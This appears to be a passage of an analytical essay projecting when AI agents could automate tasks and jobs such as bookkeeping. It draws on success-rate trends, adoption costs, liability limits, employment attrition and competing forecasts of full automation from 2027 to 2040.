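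They call this an upper bound because rising costs and physical limits on hardware could slow progress. But it isn't an upper bound if progress speeds up, and their data stop too early to show whether it has.

In the survey, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. In the fitted model, it falls by a fraction *g* × *p* each year, where *p* is the success rate, so it halves in about 0.693/(*g* × *p*) years. With *g* at 0.41, that is 2.8 years when the success rate is 60% and 1.9 years when it is 90%. Halving speeds up a little as models improve, but it never takes less than 1.7 years. Cutting the failure rate from 12% to 1% requires more than three halvings.

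The next table extends both trends. The text task starts from 70% success in the third quarter of 2025 and gains 0.36 to 0.41 a year. The software task starts from 50% in November 2026 and gains 1.37 a year.

| Success rate | 1.5-hour text task | 40-hour software task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Around the start of 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 90% | Late 2028 to mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 95% | Late 2030 to mid-2031 | Early 2029 |
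| 99% | Late 2034 to early 2036 | Early 2030 |

The software task is far longer and more likely to fail today, yet it is projected to reach 99% about five years sooner. When a bookkeeper's work could be automated therefore depends heavily on which of these trends it follows. The 99% dates are the least reliable because small changes in the shape of the curve make a large difference near 100%, though the MIT researchers tried one other curve and got similar projections. The software date is also less certain because Nguyen and Fithian warn against assuming that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond about 30 hours.

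A success rate of 97% would be good enough for drafting payment reminders, because someone can glance at each one and an awkward sentence does little harm. But if an agent prepares 200 people's pay and gets 3% wrong, six employees receive the wrong amount every month. The firm would still need someone to check the payroll, although checking it might take much less time than preparing it does now.

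### Sudden or gradual?

On the MIT trend, the success rate on a given task takes 11 or 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. On METR's trend, it takes about three years with a slope of −1.37 and about two with a slope of −2. Workers could reasonably call a change over two or three years sudden, especially if they only notice it once the agent succeeds most of the time.

A whole job would take longer to automate than a single task, because its tasks differ in length. With a 3.6-month doubling time, agents reach any given success rate on a task ten times as long about a year later. A bookkeeper's tasks might range from a two-minute invoice to a 40-hour close, a ratio of 1,200 to one. Agents would reach the same success rate on the close about three years after they reached it on the invoice.

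Employment could fall suddenly even if agents improve smoothly. Suppose a task takes a person 90 minutes. With an agent, the person spends 5 minutes giving instructions and 10 checking the result, and redoes the task from scratch if the agent has failed. The last column shows how much more of this work customers would have to buy for the firm to keep the same number of staff.

| Agent's success rate | A person's average time per task | Output needed to keep the same staff |
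|---|---|---|
| 60%, with checking | 51 minutes | 1.8 times as much |
| 88%, with checking | 26 minutes | 3.5 times as much |
| 97%, with checking | 18 minutes | 5.1 times as much |
| 97%, without checking | 5 minutes | 18 times as much |

On the MIT trend, going from 60% to 97% takes about eight years, so the first three rows show a slow decline in the work available. The drop to the last row could happen in a week, if a manager decides that the remaining errors cost less than checking for them. A firm that can't accept a 3% error rate stays at 18 minutes, and even a perfect agent would only reduce that to 15 minutes.

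### From capability to fewer jobs

There is little direct evidence on how long the other steps take. The MIT survey gave models all the information they needed, but a real firm has to supply it by connecting the agent to its files and systems. The researchers warn that these "last-mile" costs could hold back adoption, especially in smaller firms. Suppose a connection costs $40,000 and an hour of work costs $30. A firm that saves 10 hours a week recovers its money in about two and a half years, and one that saves 200 hours a week does so in under seven weeks. If the connection cost half as much, the first firm would recover its money in about 15 months. Ready-made connections in accounting software could therefore matter as much to small firms as a better model.

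The fastest integration on record is probably Anthropic's, where the share of AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. But Anthropic makes the agent, so it had no supplier to negotiate with and plenty of staff who knew how to use it. Ordinary companies plan over longer periods. Procter & Gamble's cuts, for example, run to 2030.

Liability can stop a firm from using an agent that works. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models score 2,087 work activities on whether AI could do them and how much harm a failure could cause. Their formula bases the automation score on what AI can do, but caps it at 0.3 if a failure could bring serious litigation and sets it to zero if a failure could injure or kill someone.

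Thirty-one experts also rated a sample of 100 activities. Where the models disagreed most, the experts in law, ethics and management gave an average risk of 2.86 out of 5, compared with the models' 2.51. Where the models agreed, these experts gave slightly lower ratings (3.65 against the models' 3.80). So people who work with liability were more cautious than the models only in the unclear cases.

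The limits are assumptions that stay the same however reliable AI becomes, so they are useful for ranking jobs today but not for predicting when jobs will be automated. An insurer that refuses to cover an agent with a 3% failure rate might well cover one that fails once in 100,000 cases, but a law that requires a person's signature would apply until someone changed it.

The pace of displacement also depends on how quickly an occupation can shrink. If every employer stopped replacing bookkeepers who leave, employment would fall by about 9% a year, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, and halve in seven years without layoffs. Anyone who predicts that half of bookkeeping jobs will disappear within three years is therefore predicting mass layoffs as well as an end to hiring.

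For comparison, the number of US bookkeepers fell by an average of 1% a year between 1980 and 2018. Agents could do a larger share of the job than the software of those years did, so the number could fall faster now. Still, the earlier decline shows that rising demand and new duties can spread job losses over decades.

### Forecasts of full automation

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

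Its main evidence is an estimate of AI R&D acceleration, not a time horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

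Different methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when the runs must also show a slower rate in May. These results agree fairly well, but several depend on the same few months at one company.

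Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. No speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times would have surprised METR. A speed-up at the low end of that range would give much less reason to expect a superhuman researcher next year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised this to about 75% based on preliminary data.

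Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil attributed their main disagreement to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI researchers could keep improving AI at an accelerating pace with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

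That assumption accounts for most of the gap between 2027 and 2040. If better AI greatly speeds up research, extrapolating from today's doubling times would underestimate the pace of progress, and the weaknesses of current agents might not last long. Without that speedup, progress depends on building more data centres and collecting more data, which takes years.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the METR assessment as strong evidence for one half of the assumption, that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence for the other half, that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without much more computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, which Davidson has seen some economists endorse, but it doesn't rule out a later shortage of computing power for experiments. This reading seems right, because a company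 can make quick gains by using its existing computers better and still run short of them afterwards.

People who expect slow adoption mostly dispute what happens after AI leaves the lab. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes self-improving AI seriously as a possible break with the past. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose work Gao and Huang cite, warns that forecasts based on exposure overlook the frictions of real workplaces and tasks that are hard to learn. The MIT researchers expect governments to have several years to prepare. They all argue for delay, but none of them gives a date for full automation to compare with 2027 or 2040.

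Whether agents can learn on the job matters to both disputes. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but rejects the idea that a current model such as GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because these models lack basic learning abilities. An agent that can't retain what it learns about a firm's suppliers would start each month's accounts without that knowledge. If AI research soon fixes this, adoption could speed up along with capability. Otherwise, firms will have to keep writing down what their bookkeepers know so that agents can use it.

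The forecasts also conflict less than their dates suggest, because Lifland and colleagues predict when AI will be able to do the work, while Narayanan describes what happens to jobs. AI could become able to do all of a bookkeeper's computer work in 2027, and about three-quarters of today's bookkeeping jobs would still exist in 2030 if employers cut jobs only by not replacing people who left.
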